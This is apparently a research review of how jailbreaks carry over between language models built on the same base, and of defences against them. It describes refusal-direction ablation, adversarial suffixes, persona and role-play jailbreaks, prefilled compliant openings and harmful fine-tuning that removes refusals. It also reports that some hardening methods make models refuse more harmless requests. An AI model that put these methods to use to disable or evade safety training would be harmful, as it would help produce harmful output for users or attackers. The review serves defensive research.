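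Chang and colleagues first measured the projection of each jailbreak prompt onto the model's own refusal direction. In each of twelve models built on three bases, prompts with a larger projection had a lower non-refusal rate, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.78. This is weak evidence that the projection affects refusal, because a blunt request may produce a strong refusal signal and also be easy to refuse for other reasons.

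Comparing two models on the same prompt removes whatever affects both equally. The researchers used same-data pairs, since siblings differ too little for such a comparison. For each prompt, they took the difference between the two models' projections and the difference between their non-refusal rates, then correlated the two across prompts:

link = −correlation(difference in projection, difference in non-refusal rate).

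Suppose model A's projection exceeds model B's by 2, 0 and −2 units on three prompts, and A's non-refusal rate differs from B's by −30, 0 and 30 percentage points. The link is then 1, because the model with the stronger refusal signal refuses more often, in proportion to the difference in signal. The researchers decided in advance that a link of at least 0.5 would mean the differences in vulnerability pass through the refusal direction, and a link below 0.3 would mean they arise elsewhere.

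The result depended on where the researchers measured the projection. They had chosen layer 11 of 16, at the second-to-last token of the prompt, beforehand because refusal directions there passed a standard screening in more models than anywhere else. An exploratory search of the twelve models then found stronger links at the last token in later layers, so they picked layer 13 at the last token and tested both locations on models from 24 other pretraining datasets. Across 72 same-data pairs, the link was 0.306 at layer 11 and 0.575 at layer 13. The link was stronger at layer 13 on all 24 datasets and reached at least 0.5 there on 21 of them.

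Squaring these correlations shows that differences in projection account for about 9% of the variation in vulnerability differences at layer 11 and 33% at layer 13. The correlation at layer 13 was somewhat weaker in models with 300 million parameters, at 0.492.

The search also showed that siblings can agree closely on a projection that has little bearing on which jailbreaks work. At some locations, the correlation between projections was 0.57 to 0.86 higher for siblings than for same-data pairs, but the link between projection and jailbreak success was at most 0.08. Inheriting a refusal signal is therefore not enough to explain inheriting vulnerabilities.

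### The failed harm control and two other checks

A strong projection onto the refusal direction may mean only that the model recognises a prompt as harmful. To separate refusal from recognition of harm, Chang and colleagues calculated a harm direction at the last token of the user's request, where models mainly represent harmfulness. If projections onto the harm direction were linked to vulnerability just as strongly, the link would not be specific to refusal.

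The control failed because the harm direction mostly measured how a prompt ended. Of the requests used to calculate it, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In models from 71 of the 75 pretraining runs, a prompt's last token alone accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in harm projections. The harm direction's link to vulnerability was at most 0.14 in absolute value, but a direction that mostly measures prompt endings would have a weak link whether or not recognising harm matters. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the refusal direction's link to vulnerability is specific to refusal.

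The first of two more informative checks compared only prompts that end in the same token, because the last token also accounted for 19% to 57% of the variation in refusal projections at layer 13. The link was still 0.580. The second check tested whether the projection merely reflected the words the model was about to produce. Each model's tendency to begin with a refusal, estimated from the same activations, had a link of only 0.349. Controlling for this tendency lowered the link for the refusal projection from 0.575 to 0.528.

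### Giving one model another's refusal signal

Chang and colleagues also tested whether changing the projection changes which jailbreaks succeed, which these correlations do not show. In a preliminary test, they shifted one model's projection by the same amount on every prompt. Lowering it by two standard deviations raised the average non-refusal rate from 48.4% to 74.1%, and raising it by the same amount lowered the rate to 21.4%. After shifts of half a standard deviation, the profile still correlated with the original at about 0.99. A small uniform shift thus changes how often a model fails but has little effect on which prompts it fails on.

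The main experiment used a different shift for each prompt. For two models from separate runs on the same data, here called M and O, it had four steps:

1. The researchers expressed each model's projection on every prompt as a number of standard deviations above or below that model's average, so that the two models' values were comparable.
2. For each prompt, they calculated the shift that would give M the same standardised value as O.
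3. They applied this shift along M's own refusal direction at layer 13, from the last token of the prompt through the whole answer.
4. They sampled new answers to the jailbreak prompts and compared M's new vulnerability profile with O's.

Suppose M's projections average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and its projection on one prompt is 6, one standard deviation below average. If O's projection on that prompt is half a standard deviation above O's average, M needs a shift of 1.5 × 4 = 6, which raises its projection to 12. For each prompt, M receives only O's distance from its average in standard deviations, not O's refusal direction.

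The researchers measured the effect as closure, the share of the distance between a same-data pair's correlation and a sibling pair's correlation that the change covers:

closure = (correlation of changed M with O − correlation of original M with O) / (correlation of M with its sibling − correlation of original M with O).

If M originally correlates with O at 0.80 and with its sibling at 1.00, a change that raises M's correlation with O to 0.90 has a closure of 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. A closure of 1 means that M has become as similar to O as to its sibling, and a negative closure means that M has become less similar to O.

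In the first three pairs, the change raised M's correlation with O from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90, while siblings correlated at about 0.98. In nine more pairs, the change closed the gap to the sibling level by almost the same amount. The table shows the average over all twelve pairs and the controls on the first three.

| Projection given to M | Pairs | Mean closure | Range over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
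| O's value for the same prompt | 12 | 0.492 | 0.395 to 0.622 |
| O's sibling's value for the same prompt | 3 | 0.498 | 0.457 to 0.542 |
| O's value for a different prompt | 3 | −1.229 | −1.604 to −1.007 |
| O's value for the same prompt, at layer 11 | 3 | 0.029 | −0.284 to 0.228 |
| No change | 3 | −0.020 | −0.028 to −0.013 |

Values from O's sibling moved M's profile as effectively as O's own. Models built on one base therefore share the information that moved it, as the inheritance hypothesis requires.

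Giving M the values for the wrong prompts made it much less like O. In the round-number example, a closure of −1.229 would lower the correlation from 0.80 to about 0.55. Matching each value to its prompt is clearly essential, but this control also disturbs M more than using the right prompts does. With the right prompts, the shifts had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 in the first three pairs. Differences between unrelated standardised values have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, so the larger shifts probably cause part of the fall in correlation.

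Changing the projection at layer 11 had almost no effect on average, and it moved some pairs of models closer together and others further apart. Yet ablating the refusal direction found there throughout the network at least doubled the non-refusal rate on plain harmful requests in 10 of the 12 models. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first experiment changed only one layer. Still, they suggest that a direction can be effective for disabling refusal without explaining why two models fail on different jailbreaks.

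### What half of the difference means

Closure concerns only the extra agreement that comes from sharing a base, which is a difference of about 0.17 in correlation, so half of it is roughly 0.08. The experiment was not designed to explain most of the agreement between siblings. Even after the change, M's profile correlated more closely with its own original profile (0.93–0.96) than with O's.

A difference between the models can also arise before the refusal direction and then pass through it. Layer 13 is near the end of the network, after earlier layers have interpreted the prompt. If O detects the harm in a disguised request and M doesn't, M will have the weaker refusal signal. Giving M the signal from O would then restore refusal, even though the models differ in how they represent the request. So the result is also compatible with Angell and colleagues' view that jailbreaks exploit flaws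 in how models represent text.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with other directions that control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found several such directions in larger models, and shifting M along one of them by the same amounts might have worked equally well. The researchers applied the prompt-specific shifts throughout the answer, although they had measured O's projection only at the end of the prompt. If the natural difference between the models fades or grows as they write, closure could overstate or understate its importance.

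The models in all twelve pairs have one billion parameters, the same pretraining dataset and the same post-training. They are also built on the three bases that the researchers searched to find layer 13, which may have favoured a high closure. The link at that layer held on 24 other datasets, but the researchers did not repeat the causal experiment on them.

The unexplained half could come from other refusal directions, other layers or features unrelated to refusal. Random variation in O's answers explains little of it, since closure was still 0.433 when the researchers compared the changed M with O's sibling instead of O.

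### Jailbreaks that push activations away from refusal

The clearest evidence that jailbreaks act on the refusal direction comes from adversarial suffixes, nonsense text that an automated search adds to the end of a request. Early work by Arditi and colleagues examined only one suffix in one small model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied 10,000 suffixes in each of four chat models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They tested each suffix on requests other than the one it was made for, then related its success to three quantities: the request's projection onto the refusal direction before the suffix was added, how far the suffix pushed the activation away from refusal, and how far it moved the activation at right angles to that direction.

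The push away from refusal was the strongest predictor of jailbreak success in three models. In Vicuna 13B, the request's original projection onto the refusal direction predicted success better. With the other quantities held at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 1B and 37 in Llama 2 7B. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction had a smaller effect, which was positive in two models and negative in the other two.

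The push also predicted which suffixes made for Llama 3.2 would work on Qwen 2.5. Few suffixes made for Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2, and none of the predictors was significant in that case. Because these models come from different families, suppression of the refusal direction can help explain shared jailbreaks even between models that weren't built on the same base.

Jailbreaks written in ordinary language also seem to have a common component. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) measured the average change in activations caused by each of many jailbreak types in four chat models. Most pairs of these changes had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting any one of them from the activations of previously successful jailbreaks, mostly of other types, cut the average success rate from 100% to below 14%. Subtracting a random vector of the same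 length left it at 57% to 71%.

The jailbreaks may still work in different ways, because subtracting a jailbreak's average change may just push the model towards refusal, which could stop any jailbreak regardless of how it works. The study also found that most of the effective jailbreaks weakened the models' representation of harm, but those that weakened it most were not the most successful. One persona-based jailbreak succeeded on 97% of requests in Qwen 1.5 14B while weakening this representation relatively little.

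### Jailbreaks that affect harm and refusal differently

Some jailbreaks suppress refusal but leave the model's recognition of harm largely intact. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues compared activations on jailbreak prompts with activations on ordinary requests that the model refused or answered. Jailbreaks generally resembled answered requests at the token position that mainly reflects refusal, but some still resembled harmful requests at the position that mainly reflects harm.

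In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts that assigned the model a persona lowered only the refusal projection, rewritten requests lowered only the harm projection, and requests disguised as code lowered both. Qwen 2.5 7B showed similar patterns. The rewritten requests succeeded with the refusal direction still active, so they are an exception to the paper's conclusion that successful attacks suppress that direction.

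The harm signal often returned while the models were writing their answers. During answers to persona and rewritten prompts, activations resembled those during ordinary harmful answers, but the signal was weaker for code. A model can represent the harm in its own answer and still continue, which would be expected if safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. These measurements are projections, so they do not show which changes caused the jailbreaks to succeed.

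There is causal evidence for role-play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, with and without role-play, and measured how much of the original contrast remained:

share remaining = (*d*·*r*) / (*r*·*r*),

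where *r* is the contrast for plain requests and *d* is the contrast within role-play. If *r* is (4, 0) and *d* is (1, 2), the share is 4/16 = 0.25, because only a quarter of the original contrast remains along its original direction.

In successful role-play jailbreaks, the contrast stayed strong at the tokens of the request but weakened at the formatting tokens just before the answer. Reversing selected changes at those formatting tokens made the models refuse again. This supports the idea that role-play interferes with the link between recognising harm and refusing. The effect of each part of the role-play depended on the others, so a persona or scenario that did little alone could matter when combined with other parts.

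### Explaining individual jailbreaks

Averages over a type of jailbreak can hide differences between individual prompts. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore looked for the smallest set of changes that would make a model refuse one particular jailbreak. They compared the model's activations on the jailbreak with those on the same request without it, then restored one feature at one token at a time to its value in the plain request. After each change, they recalculated which feature to restore next.

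In a Llama chat model, about six changes were enough on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20. The most important changes in early layers were at the tokens of the request, while those in later layers were almost all at punctuation and formatting tokens. This pattern is consistent with the model first interpreting the request and later determining whether to refuse. However, restoring six features could also compensate for a jailbreak that works through other features.

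How features are chosen matters a great deal. Kumar and Ahuja chose features by their estimated effect on the model's first output token. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) chose the most active features instead, and its interventions failed completely. The paper suggests that highly active features may have little influence on the answer, or that a jailbreak's effect may be spread over dozens of features that can compensate for one another.

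If jailbreaks work through different features, the share of vulnerability that passes through the refusal direction should vary with the kind of jailbreak. Chang and colleagues pooled all their prompts, so a closure of about one half could come from a mix of jailbreaks that act almost entirely through that direction and others that barely involve it. Calculating closure separately for persona prompts, rewritten requests and disguised text would test this.

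## Ways to make descendants fail differently

A jailbreak that breaks two models must break the first and also carry over to the second, so

share of prompts that break both = share that break the first × carry-over rate.

If 20% of jailbreak prompts break one model and three-quarters of those also break its sibling, then 15% break both. Developers can lower the 20% by changing how the model represents refusal, and the three-quarters by building the other model on a different base. Changing the representation has produced much larger reductions, but fine-tuning can undo them. Using a different base helps only modestly, because most of the strongest jailbreaks also work on models built on different bases.

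### Training several refusal directions

In many open chat models, ablating one direction stops most refusals, even though other directions can also control refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call such models fail-open, because they comply when one part of the refusal mechanism fails. A fail-closed model would keep refusing. To build one, Coalson and Hong start from a finished chat model and repeat four steps ten times:

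1. They search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues. They reject any direction that merely combines earlier ones.
2. They add the new direction to a list and ablate every direction on the list, at all layers and tokens, whenever the model reads a harmful request.
3. They fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests while those directions are missing.
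4. On harmless requests they ablate nothing, and train the model to keep its original next-token predictions.

Since the old directions no longer help the model refuse during training, each round has to build refusal on something else.

The directions on the list are usually not at right angles, so subtracting each projection separately would remove any shared part twice. Suppose the list contains (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (5, 2, 1). The projections are 5 and 4.6, and subtracting both components leaves (−2.76, −1.68, 1), which still extends along both directions. Coalson and Hong therefore first replace the list with perpendicular directions *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that cover the same space, and compute

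*h′* = *h* − (*h*·*q*₁)*q*₁ − … − (*h*·*q*ₖ)*q*ₖ.

Here the perpendicular directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the result is (0, 0, 1), which has no component along either original direction.

The researchers tested five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six kinds of jailbreak. For three of the six kinds, they searched for new prompts against the hardened model itself, a stricter test than reusing old prompts. The average attack success rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to provoke harmful answers and trains it to resist, came closest, with an average of 2.1%. That difference could be due to chance, but latent adversarial training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. One kind of jailbreak still succeeded against the fail-closed version of Gemma 2 9B 21.5% of the time, down from 82.0%.

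Scores on general ability tests fell by less than one percentage point in every model, and each training update took about twice as much computation as in ordinary fine-tuning. The main drawback was overcaution. On 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama 2 7B answered 72% before the training and 46% after, and Gemma 2 9B went from 100% to 76%. Llama 3 8B's rate fell by only six points, and Qwen 2.5 14B's did not fall.

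### How redundant the directions are

Coalson and Hong tested whether the directions still worked at the end of training by adding each one to the final model's activations on harmless requests. The table shows how many of the ten directions lowered the model's answer rate below each threshold.

| Model | Below 80% | Below 50% | Below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 4 | 2 |
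| Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 2 | 2 |

One study concludes that four to six directions per model still induce strong refusal. "Strong" is generous, since a direction meets the 80% threshold if it makes the model refuse just over a fifth of harmless requests. Only two or three directions per model could individually stop nearly all answers.

Ablation gives stronger evidence of robustness. In Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions together raised attack success on plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. Coalson and Hong also trained a version in which each round ablated only the newest direction. This version also had five directions that met the 80% threshold, but ablating all ten raised its attack success to 97%. A model can therefore have several directions that trigger refusal and still lose its refusals when all of them are ablated.

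The same result shows that the fail-closed model can refuse without any of the ten directions. Directions six to ten barely activated on any prompt, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in nonlinear ways that a search for directions cannot find. Their evidence that refusal became robust is therefore stronger than their explanation of how it did.

Jailbreaks still weakened the first five directions in Llama 3 8B, by between 10% and 58%. One kind of jailbreak weakened all five only modestly. Two other kinds weakened the first two directions by more than half but the other three by 25% to 45%, which fits the idea that those three sustained refusal. But measurements of activations do not show that the less affected directions caused the refusals.

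The training also did not reliably protect the later parts of a reply. When the researchers started the model's reply with the opening of a compliant answer, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 49.6% for the original models. Llama 3 8B, which resisted jailbreak prompts best, still failed at least 83.5% of the time. A model trained to spread refusal over more directions can evidently remain shallowly aligned, with its refusal still concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply.

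Fail-closed training mainly reduces the number of jailbreaks that work. If two companies fine-tune the same fail-closed model, their versions start with the same refusal mechanisms, so any jailbreak that still works on one may well work on the other. That matters less when few jailbreaks work. If only 2% of prompts break one version, at most 2% can break both.

### Hardening a single direction

Fail-closed training extends a method from Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024). They ablated one refusal direction on harmful requests while training the model to refuse them, and recalculated the direction as the model changed. They set the projection onto that direction to its average on harmless requests rather than to zero, because harmless activations are not necessarily centred at zero along it.

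The method assumes that different jailbreaks work by suppressing the same direction. Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of jailbreak moved activations against the refusal direction in three models. When they reset the activations' projection onto that direction to its average on plain harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. This is causal evidence, though raising the projection might trigger refusal even if a jailbreak had worked another way.

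Yu and colleagues report that refusal feature adversarial training makes models much more resistant to jailbreaks, but a later comparison by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, was less favourable. They tested seven defences on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and scored how harmful the answers were from 0 to 1. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the score after ablation was 0.734 with the method and 0.801 with no defence. On a combined measure of safety, answer quality and knowledge, the method did worse than no defence in five of the eight models.

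The comparison may be unfair to the original method, since Brugere and colleagues trained every defended model themselves. Coalson and Hong left the method out of their tests because it has no official code and they could not consistently reproduce its results. Even if the comparison is unfair, training a model to refuse without one direction does not reliably protect it when someone calculates a new direction afterwards.

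INSEP, the method that Brugere and colleagues propose, makes the refusal direction harder to calculate. It measures how clearly harmful and harmless requests separate along the direction:

separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance),

where the means and variances are those of the projections. If the means are 6 and 2 and both variances are 1, separability is 16/2 = 8. Moving the harmful mean to 3 lowers it to 0.5. The training reduces this number while teaching the model to reproduce its original refusals and answers, so refusal has to rely on something that the difference of means does not capture.

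INSEP reduced the harm score after ablation to 0.052 in Qwen 2.5 7B. It also had the best average on the combined measure, 0.799, compared with 0.563 for the runner-up and 0.469 for undefended models. But the same researchers designed the method and the test. The prompts they used to calculate the attack directions largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts, and they did not try optimising a new direction against the hardened model.

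### Longer refusals

Developers can also change the refusals a model learns from. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained three chat models on refusals that describe the topic neutrally, decline, and then explain why. After ablation, the original models refused 14% to 21% of 550 harmful questions, while the models trained on longer refusals refused 91% to 97%.

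Before ablation, this training lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Ablation then damaged the new models more than the originals. About 11% of the new Llama 2 7B's answers became incoherent, and its knowledge score fell from 46.4 to 41.8. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that longer refusals spread the refusal signal over more dimensions and tie it to other abilities. Consistent with this, ablation reduced the distance between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts by 38% in the original Qwen 2.5 1.5B but only 13% in the new one.

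Extra safety training could also explain some of the protection, since the new models had trained on 4,289 additional harmful requests and the researchers did not train a comparison model on the same requests with short refusals. The researchers might also have missed the refusal signal rather than found it spread out. They calculated the direction at the end of the prompt, where the model may not yet represent a refusal because the longer replies start with a description of the topic. The varied openings of these replies may help as well, since Labunets found that refusals with more varied openings were harder to ablate.

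Ablation was the only attack in the study, so the results don't show whether longer refusals stop any of the jailbreak prompts that work across sibling models.

### Disrupting harmful answers

A developer can make a model unable to continue a harmful answer instead of strengthening its refusal. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a method that trains a model so that its activations while producing harmful text no longer resemble the original ones, while its activations on harmless text and refusals stay close to what they were. If a jailbreak gets past refusal, the model should tend to produce nonsense rather than useful instructions.

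Circuit breakers could stop jailbreaks that never touch the refusal direction. But Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, achieved a 100% attack success rate against them by changing the vectors that represent input tokens. This attack requires access to the weights, so it is weak evidence about ordinary jailbreaks, but it does show that the model still has the harmful abilities.

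Circuit breakers also add little protection against ablation in some models. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) measured how strongly two models tended to refuse after ablation. Gemma 2 9B scored −16.02 with circuit breakers and −16.01 without, and Llama 3 8B scored 5.54 with them and 5.69 without. Brugere and colleagues scored the harm in the answers instead and also found almost no effect in Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored 0.797 with circuit breakers and 0.801 without. A harm score can capture the benefit of a method that produces nonsense instead of refusals, which a refusal score could miss.

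Circuit breakers helped considerably in other models. In Llama 3.2 1B, they reduced the harm score under the most damaging ablation from 0.832 to 0.286. In Mistral 7B, average harm across attacks fell to 0.011, but only 62% of answers were coherent. A low harm score may reflect a broken model, so Brugere and colleagues also measured answer quality.

### Whether the protection survives fine-tuning

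Hardening a chat model protects its descendants only if the protection survives fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues tested an extreme case by briefly training Llama 3.2 1B on harmful examples. The table compares the resulting harm scores with those after the most damaging ablation.

| Defence | After ablation | After harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | 0.637 | 0.769 |
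| Circuit breakers | 0.286 | 0.705 |
| INSEP | 0.146 | 0.717 |

The defences differ greatly after ablation but hardly at all after fine-tuning, when all seven that the researchers tested ended within 0.07 of the undefended model. The seven did not include fail-closed training or longer refusals.

Circuit breakers did better in a study of a larger model. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned hardened versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples and tested them at intervals. Circuit breakers held out for about 400 examples. The team's own method, HARC, which ties the harm direction to the refusal direction, failed after about 160, roughly as soon as ordinary safety training did. In their view, HARC failed sooner because it alters only a small part of activation space, which limits its side effects but leaves less for an attacker to undo. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because they used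 models of different sizes and different amounts of training.

Most people who adapt a chat model don't train it on harmful examples, so these tests are harsher than normal use. But Du, Fan and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can also destroy refusal. To test whether hardening helps in that case, researchers need to fine-tune the hardened model and its unhardened original on the same harmless tasks and compare how much refusal each one loses.

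Coalson and Hong's experiments stop at the end of fail-closed training, and those of Abu Shairah and colleagues stop at ablation. In principle, a model with several refusal mechanisms could lose one during fine-tuning and keep the rest. But fine-tuning changes many weights at once and could weaken every mechanism, for example by making earlier layers pass on a weaker signal about harm. If the weakened mechanisms survived, a developer might be able to strengthen them again, as Chhabra and colleagues did with a parent's refusal direction.

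*Gradient Immunity* (2026) offers some evidence that a defence can survive further training on harmless data. It tested a different method, which adds a layer at the end of the network and uses a threshold to separate harmful inputs from safe ones. During further training on ordinary instructions, the best threshold shifted at first and then became fairly stable in all six combinations of model and dataset. However, the researchers froze part of the defence and updated only the last five of the original layers. A company fine-tuning a downloaded model could change every layer, so the threshold might be less stable in the resulting model.

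### Adding a model from another base

A system can use two models and answer a request only if neither refuses, so that a jailbreak has to get past both. The second model helps less when more jailbreaks carry over to it. Chang and colleagues called a prompt reliable on a model if the model refused it at most one time in ten. Reliable prompts carried over to siblings 75.0% of the time and to same-data partners 60.9% of the time. For models whose bases had learned from different data, the rate was only slightly lower, at 58.7%.

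About 16.2% of the prompts were reliable on both siblings. Dividing by the carry-over rate gives the share that was reliable on one model, 0.162/0.750, or about 21.6%. If two models failed independently, the share reliable on both would be 0.216 × 0.216, or about 4.7%. For 1,000 jailbreak prompts, of which 216 reliably break the first model, the numbers are:

| Second model | Carry-over rate | Prompts that reliably break both | Prompts that reliably break only one |
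|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling | 75.0% | 162 | 108 |
| Same-data partner | 60.9% | 132 | 170 |
| Model with a base from other data | 58.7% | 127 | 179 |
| Imaginary independent model | 21.6% | 47 | 339 |

Replacing the sibling with a model from a new pretraining run on the same data reduces the number of shared jailbreaks from 162 to 132. If the two models failed independently, they would share only 47, so the new run achieves about a quarter of the possible reduction. Changing the pretraining data as well removes only five more. Estimating the risk for the same-data pair by multiplying the two failure rates assumes independence, and so underestimates the number of shared jailbreaks by a factor of almost three.

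All these models had the same post-training, so they share any gaps in their safety examples, whatever their base. The absolute numbers are too high because the classifier often mistook refusals for compliance, so the comparison between rows is more informative than any single row. The results also come from models with only one billion parameters.

Chang and colleagues also tested the rule of refusing whenever either model refuses. They predicted that adding a same-data partner would reduce the share of reliable jailbreaks at least 1.5 times as much as adding a sibling, but the observed ratio was 1.28. The table implies a ratio of about 1.56, since the partner stops 84 of the first model's 216 jailbreaks and the sibling stops 54. The observed ratio is probably lower partly because even a sibling adds a second chance to refuse. If each model answers a prompt 90% of the time and their refusals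 are independent, both answer only 81% of the time, so the prompt no longer counts as a reliable jailbreak.

The new base did not detectably increase mistaken refusals. The rate was 0.2 percentage points higher with a same-data partner than with a sibling, well within the margin of error. Any system of this kind still has to run two models, and it refuses every harmless request that either of them refuses.

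Using more bases reduces the overlap further, but slowly. For six models from one dataset, two on each of three bases, 6.8% of prompts were reliable on all six. If the three sibling pairs had failed independently, the figure would have been 0.162³, or about 0.4%. Across 75 models, each from a different pretraining run, 0.5% of prompts were still reliable on every model.

A reduction from 162 to 132 helps little against an attacker who can test many prompts on the system, because they need only one that works and would still have plenty. It helps more against an attacker who finds a jailbreak on one model and must send it to the other without testing it first.

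Changing the safety data costs far less than pretraining a new base model and could make two models' vulnerabilities differ more. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, models' vulnerability profiles were less correlated when only the safety data differed than when only the base differed, except on the HarmBench jailbreaks. The profiles were least correlated when both differed.

New safety data can also change how often a model fails. On two further pretraining datasets, the replacement data lowered the average non-refusal rate from about 52% to 36% and 38%. A developer choosing a second model therefore has reason to pick one with both a different base and different safety data. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because correlations can't be converted directly into the rate at which jailbreaks carry over from one model to another.

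### Safety classifiers that share a base

Many systems use a safety classifier instead of a second chat model. The classifier labels requests or answers as harmful, and is often a fine-tuned language model. Brugere and colleagues, for example, scored harm with a classifier built on Gemma 2B. If a classifier and the chat model it screens are built on the same base, both might misread the same disguised request.

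The most extreme form of sharing is a classifier that reads the chat model's activations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* compares its training method with such a monitor, which stops the model when it detects harmful content. The monitor should catch jailbreaks that suppress refusal but leave the harm recognisable, as some persona prompts do. It would have more trouble with jailbreaks that also keep the chat model from recognising the harm, because the model's activations are its only input.

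A separate classifier built on the same base falls between such a monitor and an unrelated model. It computes its own activations, and it can read the finished answer, where the harm may be plain even if the request was disguised. Its training also differs from the chat model's much more than siblings' training differs. The 75.0% carry-over rate between siblings is therefore probably too high for this case. But models with the same base still agreed closely on the HarmBench jailbreaks when their safety data differed, so different training may not remove the overlap.

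The design that Chang and colleagues used for chat models could measure this directly. Researchers would take two bases from separate pretraining runs on the same data, build a chat model on one, and train a classifier on each base with the same examples. They would then count how many successful jailbreaks each classifier missed. They would repeat the test with a chat model built on the other base to check whether one classifier was better overall. If the classifier that shared the chat model's base missed more jailbreaks both times, the shared base would be the most likely cause.
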